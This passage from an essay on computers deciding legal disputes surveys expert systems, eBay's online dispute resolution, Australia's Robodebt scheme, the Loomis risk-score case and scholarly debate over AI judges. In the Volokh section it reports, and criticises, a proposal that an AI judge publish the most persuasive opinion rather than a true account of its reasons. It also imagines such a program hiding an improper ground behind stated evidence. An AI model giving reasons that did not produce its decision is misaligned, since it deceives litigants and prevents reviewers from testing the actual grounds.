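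Leith's other evidence was that hardly anybody used these "expert systems", programs that apply an expert's rules. One that advised magistrates on sentencing never got past demonstrations. Its makers expected it to free magistrates from remembering the legal authorities, but Leith doubted that magistrates found technical law the hard part of their job. The British government's Alvey programme, which backed expert systems heavily, spent £200 million of public money on computing research. By 2000, according to Leith, most researchers had lowered their expectations and spoke of decision support instead.

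Leith had reason to be sceptical of the sales talk, but his barristers are a poor guide to how clear the rules are in general. They mostly see disputes that two sides have chosen to fight, and people seldom hire them when the answer is obvious. He also dismissed working systems as little better than "a list of boxes to tick", but such a list may be enough for someone who wants to know her tax bill.

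### Programs that argue

Researchers in AI and law accepted part of the criticism. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) recommended programs with a single fixed interpretation for routine administration. For vague or ambiguous law, it proposed programs that hold several, possibly conflicting interpretations, and described these programs as better for advising citizens. Bench-Capon (1994) defended putting legislation at the core of a system but said the system also needed case law and interpretative material.

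Another group of researchers moved away from ordinary deduction, in which a conclusion stays proved whatever facts arrive later. Lawyers, by contrast, may have to abandon a conclusion when an exception comes to light. Verheij, a Dutch professor of AI who has worked on this subject since the 1990s, credits a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung with showing that several theories of such reasoning could be based on a single relation, in which one argument attacks another.

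Suppose Marsh argues that Doyle must pay because the carpet has a mark. Doyle replies that the mark is ordinary wear, and Marsh counters with evidence that it is nail varnish. Since no argument challenges that evidence, the program rejects Doyle's argument and accepts Marsh's first one again. If Doyle then produces a message in which Marsh's decorator admits to the spill, the program withdraws its conclusion that Doyle must pay. The program can work out which arguments survive, but people must supply the arguments and say whether one defeats another.

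In 1987 Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO, a program that compared a new dispute with past cases. It could cite a precedent for one side and then point out, for the other side, how that precedent differed from the new dispute. HYPO came closer than D'Amato's weighted facts to what lawyers do with cases, because it produced arguments that a judge could consider rather than a verdict.

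These researchers had not given up on computer judges. In his 1991 inaugural lecture in Leiden, "Kunnen computers rechtspreken?" ("Can computers adjudicate?"), Jaap van den Herik proposed three months of faultless legal advice as the test of a computer judge. Verheij describes him as an optimist who knew the obstacles, which included interpretation and keeping a system up to date. A program's rules can become obsolete as soon as a legislature amends a statute or a court reads it differently. In 1999 van den Herik added empathy and the creation of new law to the list.

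Verheij took the argument further in *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, an address he gave in Montreal in 2019. He rejected the "subsumption model", in which a judge decides a case by applying fixed rules to fixed facts. His example was a 1967 Dutch case about a sign on a tower that said "The Netherlands disarm". A provincial landscape regulation seemed to forbid the sign, but the Dutch Supreme Court held that the regulation was not binding because it conflicted with freedom of speech. To reach that result, the court had to treat the sign as speech and then resolve a conflict between the regulation and the constitution, which it could not have done by applying a rule about signs.

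Verheij therefore describes a legal decision as a theory that people build and test in critical discussion, revising the facts, the rules and the conclusion until they fit. His phrase "AI as law" means that AI systems should work this way too, constructing competing views of a problem and testing them against each other. He thinks the older rule-based programs work well in stable fields with clear problems and many cases, such as tax and social security. For example, the Dutch prosecution service's website quotes a €60 fine for a broken bicycle light after a few clicks.

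*Organize AI in the same way as the law* (Posthuma, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Verheij did not yet consider AI reliable enough to decide whether somebody is guilty of a crime. He said that AI now gives correct answers fairly well but still has trouble with reasoning and ethical choices, and that the reasons a language model states for its answers are often wrong. Some of his colleagues reply that people make mistakes too, which he called an interesting question. His objection belongs to the competence argument, so better models could overcome it. Applying it requires knowing how often human judges are wrong and how much better a machine must be, and he gave no figure for either.

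### Settling on a figure without judging

In the late 1990s, companies such as Cybersettle in the United States offered a way to settle insurance claims without legal reasoning, called "blind bidding". The method suits disputes in which the parties disagree only about an amount of money. Each side enters a figure that the other cannot see. If the figures are close enough, the software sets the settlement halfway between them. Otherwise, it keeps both figures hidden and lets both sides bid again.

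Marsh and Doyle could use it to settle how much of the deposit he keeps. Suppose they agree beforehand to settle if the offer is at least 80% of the demand. If Marsh demands *D* and Doyle offers *O*, the software checks whether *O* ≥ 0.8 × *D* and, if so, sets the payment at (*D* + *O*) ÷ 2.

| Round | Marsh's secret demand | Doyle's secret offer | Lowest offer that makes a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
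| 1 | £500 | £150 | £400 | No deal |
| 2 | £420 | £240 | £336 | No deal |
| 3 | £360 | £300 | £288 | Deal at £330 |

Marsh receives £330 and Doyle gets back £845 of her £1,175. Secrecy helps because a party who openly makes a generous offer shows she is willing to give way, and the other side may wait for more. Under blind bidding, Marsh never learns from a failed round that Doyle had gone up to £240.

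If £360 really was the least Marsh would accept, the deal gave him £30 less than that, so the method gives him a reason to demand more than his true minimum. Doyle likewise has a reason to offer less than her true maximum. When both do this, they can miss a deal that would have suited them both.

The software doesn't determine whether the mark was damage. An adjudicator would have rejected Marsh's cleaning claim for lack of evidence, but here he can be paid without any if Doyle's offer comes close to his demand. She might offer more than she owes because she needs the rest of her deposit for her next flat. If she believes she owes nothing and bids zero, no positive demand from Marsh will produce a deal. Unlike the AI arbitrators of the 2020s, blind bidding leaves the decision with the parties, who can each refuse to change their bids. It therefore satisfies much of the participation argument,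 but it does so without settling who is right.

### eBay's sixty million disputes

In March 1999 the auction site eBay put a link on its website to a pilot online dispute resolution service run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts. Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that about 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators resolved several million disputes over the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other.

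In 2003 eBay brought the work in-house and hired Colin Rule to design a system. Rule (2017) reports in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* that about 1% of purchases led to a problem, which amounted to more than 60 million disputes a year, with an average value of about $100. A staff of 1,000 mediators would each have had to handle 60,000 disputes a year, or about 240 every working day. By eBay's own count, software resolved 90% of disputes without human help, but this figure does not measure whether the outcomes were fair.

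Rule built the system in stages. The first used software to identify the problem. A buyer worried that a parcel had not arrived after four days might learn that parcels from that seller took seven days on average, and decide not to pursue the dispute. Next, the buyer and seller negotiated through the site. If they could not agree, eBay and its payment company, PayPal, decided the case, and either party could insist on that stage. Rule rejected a system that only helped people negotiate, because a seller who already had the money could gain by stalling.

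Disputes over unpaid items on eBay usually needed no staff. The seller reported the item, and the buyer had seven days to say that he had paid, wanted to pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could then close the discussion and give him a "strike", and eBay suspended buyers who collected too many strikes too quickly. A buyer could appeal, and the software granted every first appeal automatically, though buyers did not know this. First appeals made up 98% of all appeals, so staff reviewed only a few thousand appeals a year, although the process handled millions of cases. eBay could be this lenient because wrongly cancelling a strike did it little harm. A court could not adopt the same rule, because the losing party could overturn any judgment simply by appealing.

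Faster resolution also meant somewhat less participation. Buyers who complained about an item chose their reasons from a series of forms, and software wrote their first message for them. Rule gave them no open text box because angry openings tended to spoil the negotiation that followed. Sellers, who had more to gain from a friendly settlement, could write freely. Fuller would have asked whether a buyer with an unusual complaint had received a hearing. But Rule found that users wanted a fair outcome as quickly as possible and had no interest in building relationships with strangers. This gives some support to D'Amato's guess about what ordinary litigants want, although these users were shoppers, not litigants.

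Rule suggested that the justice systems of the future may resemble eBay more than today's courts. But unlike most courts, eBay held a record of each sale and could suspend accounts. It could also prevent disputes by changing how people traded, whereas a judge in Doyle's case cannot change her tenancy agreement before she signs it. When eBay made sellers state their return policies in more detail, disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in one quarter.

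In 2005, eBay's car sellers complained that some buyers were threatening them with bad ratings to extract extra payments. To decide whether a rating was unfair, somebody had to judge whether the buyer had made "a good faith effort", had left the rating within "a reasonable amount of time" or had demanded "excessive value". Loevinger had thought words like these too vague for a computer in 1949. Rule sent such cases to human reviewers at three outside organisations. So even the company that had automated more disputes than anyone else used software mainly where the rules were clear or the parties could settle between themselves, and left people to decide what "reasonable" meant. The reviews cost eBay nothing, because whoever challenged a rating paid a $130 fee. That was more than the average eBay dispute was worth, but a car seller could lose over $1,000 in sales from one bad rating.

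## Automated official decisions that went wrong, 2013 to 2023

People chose to trade on eBay, and a wrong decision there seldom cost them more than the price of an item. Citizens cannot choose whether to deal with their government. Most disputes between a citizen and the state begin with an official's decision, such as an order to repay a benefit. The decision usually stands unless the citizen asks the agency to reconsider, appeals to a tribunal or, in some cases, goes to court. In 2015 Australia began letting software make such decisions about welfare debts, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

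### How averaging created false debts

Australian law set a person's benefit by her income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the service that pays benefits. The tax office had employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole tax year. As the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the software divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging. It then compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was high enough to reduce her benefit, the software inferred an overpayment.

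Suppose Karen Ellis earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing and truthfully reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

- total earnings: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- averaged earnings: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
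- benefit due on the averaged earnings: A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$150
- supposed overpayment: 13 × (A$600 − A$150) = A$5,850

Ellis received exactly what the law allowed, so she owes nothing. But averaging moves half her wages into months when she had no job, which creates a debt of A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Ellis's employer could have prevented her false debt by telling the tax office exactly when she left, but employers only had to give the tax year.

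### Taking out the staff

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it had used a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's account of the older procedure. Each year, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply precise pay records. An officer who followed this procedure for Ellis would have learned that she left her job halfway through the year, and would have closed the file.

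Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. The government expected the package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this one measure, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, sent people letters telling them to go online to confirm or correct their income. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its staff had once reviewed in a year.

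The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. In the deposit dispute, Marsh has to prove his claim against Doyle, but under Robodebt the department asserted a debt and the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful.

Many people did not reply. The department used old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Replying could be just as risky. If Ellis went online and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the software would average the amount and bill her without warning her first. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts that came from averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so although people had a right to challenge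 it, they had little idea what to dispute.

### Warnings, court cases and compensation

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculating payments would not change.

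By January 2017 the press was reporting many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was examining the scheme. Officials gave him a misleading account of the legal advice, and in April he reported that the system's rules complied with the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

Meanwhile, some recipients were winning appeals. Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to May 2017 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal refused to accept averaging as proof of a debt. The department corrected those people's files but kept using averaging. It did not appeal the decisions, though an appeal might have produced a ruling for everyone. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

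Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice, and was told that averaged figures could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and, in the second case, *Amato*, agreed to a court declaration that the debt was invalid.

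Over four years the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 it also paid A$112 million to settle a class action. When Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy.

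The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. In July 2023 it reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and the prime minister, Albanese, quoted that finding the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The lawyers went back to court with a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for a compensation fund.

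In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the new settlement in June 2026. No court had tried the claim against the officials, but he thought it was strong for the period from 2017, when the scheme's faults were plain. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The fund also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrator expects to finish the individual payments by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

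Few people have been held accountable for it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people, and it did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

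### Did removing people cause the harm?

One explanation is that the harm came from taking people out of the decision. The Royal Commission gave this view some support. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also described the software as extremely rigid and unable to depart from its defined actions. The change in procedure fits this explanation, because a compliance officer who telephoned Ellis's employer would have found the mistake that the software could not.

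On the other reading, people caused the harm by writing an unlawful rule and then ignoring everyone who told them it was unlawful. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, said that the machine had not failed and blamed people's poor judgement about what it could do. There is good evidence for this reading too. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, which also treated unconfirmed tax data as enough to create a debt. The software did its sums correctly, and with lawful rules and real fortnightly pay records, it could have calculated Ellis's benefit without any help.

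The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful comparison because officials and judges took part throughout. Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without seeing why the model had scored them so high.

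The officials often stopped the allowance and demanded that parents repay all of it, even over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros as a result. When parents appealed, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Staff also investigated whole childcare agencies without using the model and treated all of their customers as suspects. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost savings, jobs or homes. A parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

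The Dutch case supports the second reading. A rule like Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which broadly forbids only decisions made without human involvement, would not have helped a parent whose file an official had reviewed. Officials and judges were involved, but they applied a harsh rule and often presumed that the parents were at fault.

The first reading still explains how Robodebt reached 433,000 people, which the second does not. Staff applying the same formula by hand would also have produced false debts, but much more slowly, and some might have noticed the error. An official protects citizens if she has the time to make enquiries and the authority to act on what she finds. Having an official approve 20,000 averaged debts a week at the end of the Robodebt process would have added little protection.

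### A secret score in front of a judge

In the United States, Eric Loomis objected to software that only advised the judge. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said in 2013 that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses an interview and the offender's record to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited the rating among his reasons for sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

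Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company treated its method of weighting the answers as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described how groups of similar offenders behave, and so gave the judge little information about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), holding that a judge may consider such a score as one factor among several, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required each report to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had raised doubts about whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

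The court noted that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Checking the facts is only a partial answer, because an offender may agree with every fact and still dispute how much each one counts. The British Nationality Act program could show a user the chain of rules behind its result, but COMPAS gave Loomis nothing similar. The court's second point helps to justify his own sentence but not the general practice of using scores in sentencing. A judge has reason to read a score only if it can affect the sentence, and in that case the offender needs to be able to test it.

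A federal court in West Virginia was stricter about a secret algorithm for setting health benefits. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) describes a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities whose yearly funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using its own algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. The court ruled in her favour because the contractor had not revealed which factors the algorithm used or given a reason specific to her, which created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions. One difference is that Loomis's judge gave other reasons for the sentence, while the woman had only the algorithm's figure.

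### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, had proposed safeguards for such systems in "Technological Due Process" (2008), seven years before Robodebt. "Due process" is the constitutional requirement that the government give people fair notice and a fair hearing before it takes something from them. Citron argued that automation weakens both, because people can't challenge a decision nobody can explain, and programmers can accidentally change the law when they turn it into code. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules, leading to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Leith had raised the same objection to the nationality program, but the misreadings in Colorado were on a much larger scale and deprived people of food and medical care.

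Citron wanted each system to record the facts and rules behind every decision, so that people could see why they had lost. She would have required officials who heard appeals to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's answer, to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She also wanted agencies to test their software, open the code to outside scrutiny, and leave decisions that need discretion to people. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, places her among the first to argue that automation upsets traditional procedural safeguards.

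Her record of facts and rules would have shown Ellis A$1,000 of wages in a fortnight when she had no job, and she could have pointed out the mistake at once. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that people have a clear route to a review, that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also wanted a public body to audit such systems.

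In November 2023, the government accepted the proposals for a legal framework and an audit body (UTS, 2023). But according to an April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), nothing had changed. In the current system it described, a tribunal can order a new assessment, but the software then makes the decision again. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out other recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman.

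Better procedure has limits when officials do not want to know that they are wrong. Robodebt's managers continued the scheme despite adverse legal advice and tribunal rulings. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt new legal advice in 2018, reviewed the reforms that followed in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He concluded that they protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

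### The case for AI in high-volume decisions

Human officials also make many mistakes, and they are often slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could improve high-volume agency decisions that have fairly definite criteria, such as decisions on benefits and permits. The US Social Security Administration alone decides millions of disability claims a year. An applicant who loses may get only a form letter that cites obscure regulations.

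In Caputo's basic version, the AI system assists a human adjudicator by pointing out evidence she may have missed and similar cases that ended differently. It can also tell the applicant why she lost, for instance that her medical records did not show she was unable to do a desk job, and what evidence might help on appeal. Caputo adds that the explanation must give the actual reasons for the decision, not a justification the agency made up later to discourage an appeal.

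More ambitiously, an agency could give the task to one or a few systems and test them. If a court ordered the agency to correct its software, the correction would apply to every later case, whereas a successful appeal against one biased adjudicator among a thousand corrects one decision and may not change how she decides the next. Auditors could also check a sample of decisions to estimate how often the system is wrong.

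Robodebt shows that this argument depends on how an agency responds to rulings against it. A single change to the software could have stopped the averaging everywhere, but the department treated each tribunal ruling as a correction to one file. Caputo's safeguards are meant to make such faults harder to ignore. Agencies would keep a public dossier on each system's purpose, data, test results and changes, and people could challenge a decision in court on the ground that the dossier was inadequate. A change that substantially altered the results would need the same kind of procedure as a rule change. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its system properly.

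The proposal is plausible for arithmetic and checking documents, but less convincing for disability decisions, which Caputo includes among those that leave officials little discretion. Whether pain prevents somebody from working can be as open a question as whether Doyle used her carpet reasonably. Caputo makes a legal argument and reports no trial in which AI reduced an agency's errors. He also acknowledges the risks of automation bias, hidden reasoning and errors that spread across many cases.

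People might not accept a system's decisions even if they are accurate. Abiri argues that people accept authority when they recognise who made the rules, understand the reasons and can get a credible review. He wants that review to be able to correct the rule as well as the individual result. The tribunal members who rejected averaging could correct only the result, so a recipient who won her appeal had her own file corrected, but the letters kept going out to other recipients.

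## The argument over AI judges before language models, 2018 to 2022

Robodebt's software applied an unlawful rule, so its failure did not settle whether a good program could decide cases well, or whether such a program should be a judge. Legal scholars argued about both questions between 2018 and 2022, mostly with hypothetical programs in mind, because no program could yet write a convincing judgment.

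### Judging a judge by the written opinion

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019), a law professor at UCLA, asked what should follow if somebody built a program that wrote legal arguments as persuasively as a lawyer. He admitted that this might never happen. But if it did, he thought the same technology could produce AI judges, and that people should accept them if their written opinions persuaded expert readers, regardless of how the program worked internally.

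He proposed a test named after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human judge does. The standard is the average judge because most litigants don't get the best one.

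The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome, estimate how persuasive the panel would find each one, and choose the outcome with the most persuasive opinion. In the deposit dispute, it might draft three opinions, awarding Marsh nothing, £300 and the full £620. If it scored their persuasiveness at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, it would award £300 and publish the second opinion.

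Volokh chose persuasion as the test because lawyers disagree about which results are correct, fair or wise. He reasoned that a reader persuaded by an opinion believes its result is right, so it would make no sense for her to call its author a bad judge. He made an exception for questions of fact, where he would show the contestants recordings of witnesses from cases in which the organisers already knew the truth, for instance because conclusive evidence had surfaced later.

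The software would begin as an assistant that drafts whatever the judge asks for, and later it would propose the result as well. If judges almost never had to change its drafts, the court could "promote" it to judge, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work once it makes her a partner. Volokh suggested trying this first in arbitration, where both parties can consent. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results. He thought AI judges in the ordinary federal courts would require an amendment to the US Constitution.

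Volokh also answered several objections. One is that following a rule takes more than producing the right output, because a person learns what a rule means by growing up among people who live by it. In reply, Volokh imagined two machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules supplied by programmers, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If a panel of experts found Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, he would prefer Robby. He treated compassion the same way, since the panel could also assess which judgments were the most compassionate. On prejudice, he argued that testers can give a program a case, have it forget the case, and then present it again with only the defendant's race changed, a test nobody can reliably run on a human judge.

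His weakest answer concerns honesty. Volokh wanted the program to offer the most persuasive explanation, "not to write a true account of why the result was reached". He replied that human judges often don't know why they reached a decision either. That may be so, but Fuller's theory suggests that a hearing means little unless the stated reasons are the ones that produced the result. In practice, if the program ruled against Doyle because of her postcode but justified the ruling with evidence about carpet fibres, she would spend her appeal arguing about the fibres. Testing can uncover such hidden grounds, but only if somebody thinks to test for them.

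His comparison with ordinary judges is harder to dismiss. Someone who rejects an AI judge for being biased, slow to adapt or hard to understand has to show that the available human judges do better. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* reported that experts disagreed over whether a program that matched a human judge's work would be good enough if it could not think like a person.

### Results and consistency

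Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, argued in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) that people with a legal problem want a fair and final result, not lawyers and courtrooms. He saw a court as a service that need not be a place. He proposed that human judges first decide smaller cases online, with decisions by AI as a later possibility.

This develops D'Amato's guess that most people would rather have a cheap and prompt decision. Such a decision suits Marsh, who wants his money, but it suits other litigants less well. Parents who sue a hospital over a child's death may want to hear a doctor explain herself in public, which makes the hearing part of the result they seek.

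Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein had a different complaint about human judges in *Noise* (2021). They used "noise" to mean variation between judgments that ought to be the same. In one study they cited, 208 US federal judges considered 16 imaginary cases and unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three.

The book separates noise from bias, which is an error in the same direction every time. It measures overall error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which gives a simple formula:

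overall error = bias² + noise²

Suppose that £300 is the right award for Marsh's carpet. Compare three ways of deciding a large number of identical claims:

- Human adjudicators award £200 half the time and £400 the other half. Their average is right, so the error is 0² + 100² = 10,000.
- Program A always awards £320. Its error is 20² + 0² = 400.
- Program B always awards £150. Its error is 150² + 0² = 22,500.

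Consistency is an advantage only when the bias is small. Program A does better than the adjudicators even though it never gets the award exactly right, while Program B is just as consistent and does worst of all. Robodebt was like Program B, because it treated everyone with the same records alike and was wrong about many of them.

The formula also assumes that a right answer exists. That is plausible for the value of a two-year-old carpet, but less so for whether a tenant used it reasonably. When adjudicators disagree about that, the rule may be unclear, and their disagreement is how a higher court or a legislature finds out. Guidelines and more structured procedures can also reduce the variation between people that *Noise* describes, so AI judges are not the only remedy.

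### Law that people can argue about

Volokh, Susskind and *Noise* all evaluated judges by what they produce. Their opponents replied that a court's authority also comes from how it reaches a decision. Hildebrandt bases her version of this argument on the fact that modern law is written text. Once a text is public, its author can't control how other people read it, so neither the legislature that passes a statute nor the ministers who enforce it can dictate what it means.

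Hildebrandt sees the vagueness of legal language as "not a 'bug' but a 'feature'", because it lets citizens challenge the government's reading of its own rules and lets courts adapt those rules to new circumstances. The law must also be predictable, so a court eventually settles the meaning, but only after hearing the arguments.

Developers of software that predicts judgments from past cases decide in advance whether to include only published judgments, how to label the facts of each case, and what counts as an accurate prediction. Hildebrandt points out that such choices can amount to an interpretation of the law that lawyers never see. If a deposit scheme trained its software only on disputes that reached an adjudicator, the data would leave out landlords who dropped weak claims after a polite letter. Doyle could not challenge that selection of data the way she could challenge an adjudicator's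 reading of her agreement.

Hildebrandt wants the means of challenging such systems to be part of the technology, so that a citizen doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A tenants' association might, for example, have the right to run Doyle's file through a rival program and put the two results before a judge. Her argument rules out software whose interpretation nobody can contest, but it doesn't require courts to avoid all such software.

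The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects procedure to the rule of law. According to Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), he considers it central to what people ordinarily mean by legality that they can offer their own interpretation of the law, relate it to their circumstances and have an impartial forum weigh what they say. In his view, these guarantees respect people because they assume that a person may have her own opinion about how a rule applies to her.

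Waldron's claim is broader than Fuller's, which was about what makes a process adjudication. If a government closed its courts and settled every claim by accurate prediction, it could accept Fuller's claim and say that it no longer adjudicated. On Waldron's account, it would also have given up something essential to governing by law.

Much depends on whether respect requires a human listener. Volokh acknowledged that some people think human dignity entitles them to have other people hear their claims. He expected this feeling to fade, as hostility to life insurance and in vitro fertilisation had. He may be right, but people can get used to a practice that treats them badly, so a change in public feeling would not show that Waldron was wrong.

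### Would AI change what people expect of justice?

Both sides so far compare AI judges with human ones by a fixed standard. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, argued that AI would change that standard. They distinguished "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standardised rules. They expected AI to encourage codified justice because it offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality. Once people came to value codified justice more, AI judges would look better to them.

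A deposit scheme could change in this way without anyone planning it. An adjudicator might now sometimes let a tenant off part of a small charge because the landlord was slow to fix a leak, while software would apply the standard deduction each time. After ten years of using the software, landlords and tenants might see the standard deduction as justice and the adjudicator's exception as favouritism. Re and Solow-Niederman expected the greatest effect in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people now care most about discretion.

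Re and Solow-Niederman warned that AI could make the legal system harder to understand, more dependent on data, more alienating and more disillusioning. Volokh recounts one way the disillusionment could arise. Companies that sell AI judges will have a reason to advertise the faults of human ones, and the public may lose confidence in courts altogether. Re and Solow-Niederman recognised that this loss might be healthy if the courts don't deserve that confidence. They thought the obvious response, leaving moral questions to people and routine ones to software, had problems of its own. The response they found most promising was for government to take a larger part in shaping the market for AI justice.

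Their argument was a forecast, made when they had no AI courts to study. Legislatures can also codify justice without AI, and American sentencing guidelines already work much like an algorithm. Still, the forecast points to a problem with Volokh's test, because the experts on his panel would have worked for years in a system full of AI drafts and might prefer opinions that resemble those drafts.

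In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) rejects the ideal of a perfect norm, a rule so precise that it has one correct answer for every case. The ideal is old. Günther cites Hannah Arendt, who found that Aristotle compared the perfect law to a plumb line and a compass. AI makes the ideal look attainable, because a government could combine a general goal with data about each citizen. His example, from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, is a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour that applies to a single motorist, and takes account of how long she has been driving, the weather and the exact time of day. Casey and Niblett call such an instruction a "microdirective". Such rules would leave courts little to interpret.

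Günther gives two main reasons for thinking this a false ideal. The first concerns power. If each driver has a private speed limit, only the state knows all the limits, so citizens can't compare their treatment, put themselves in one another's place or campaign together against an unfair rule. The second is that people who only follow instructions may lose the capacity to judge for themselves and to criticise the law. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to make the law as well as obey it, and both roles require them to give reasons and demand them. He adds that legal judgment must be "role-reversible", meaning that the person who judges could also be in the position of the person judged, whereas an AI judge will never have to pay a deposit or stand trial.

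His essay is mostly about making and enforcing laws, and it is less useful on judging. He thinks it would be hard to object to AI tools that help a judge assess whether somebody was negligent, and he treats the whole matter as one of degree. His criticism of the perfect norm also doesn't apply directly to Volokh's machine, which would weigh vague standards such as reasonableness and write an argument about them. The requirement of role reversal does apply to the machine, because no improvement in its opinions would satisfy that requirement.

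### A right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, argued against a general legal right to a human decision, which these objections might support if they are sound. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, his article "A Right to a Human Decision" found each possible justification inadequate: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people need them to take part and receive reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm others in society.

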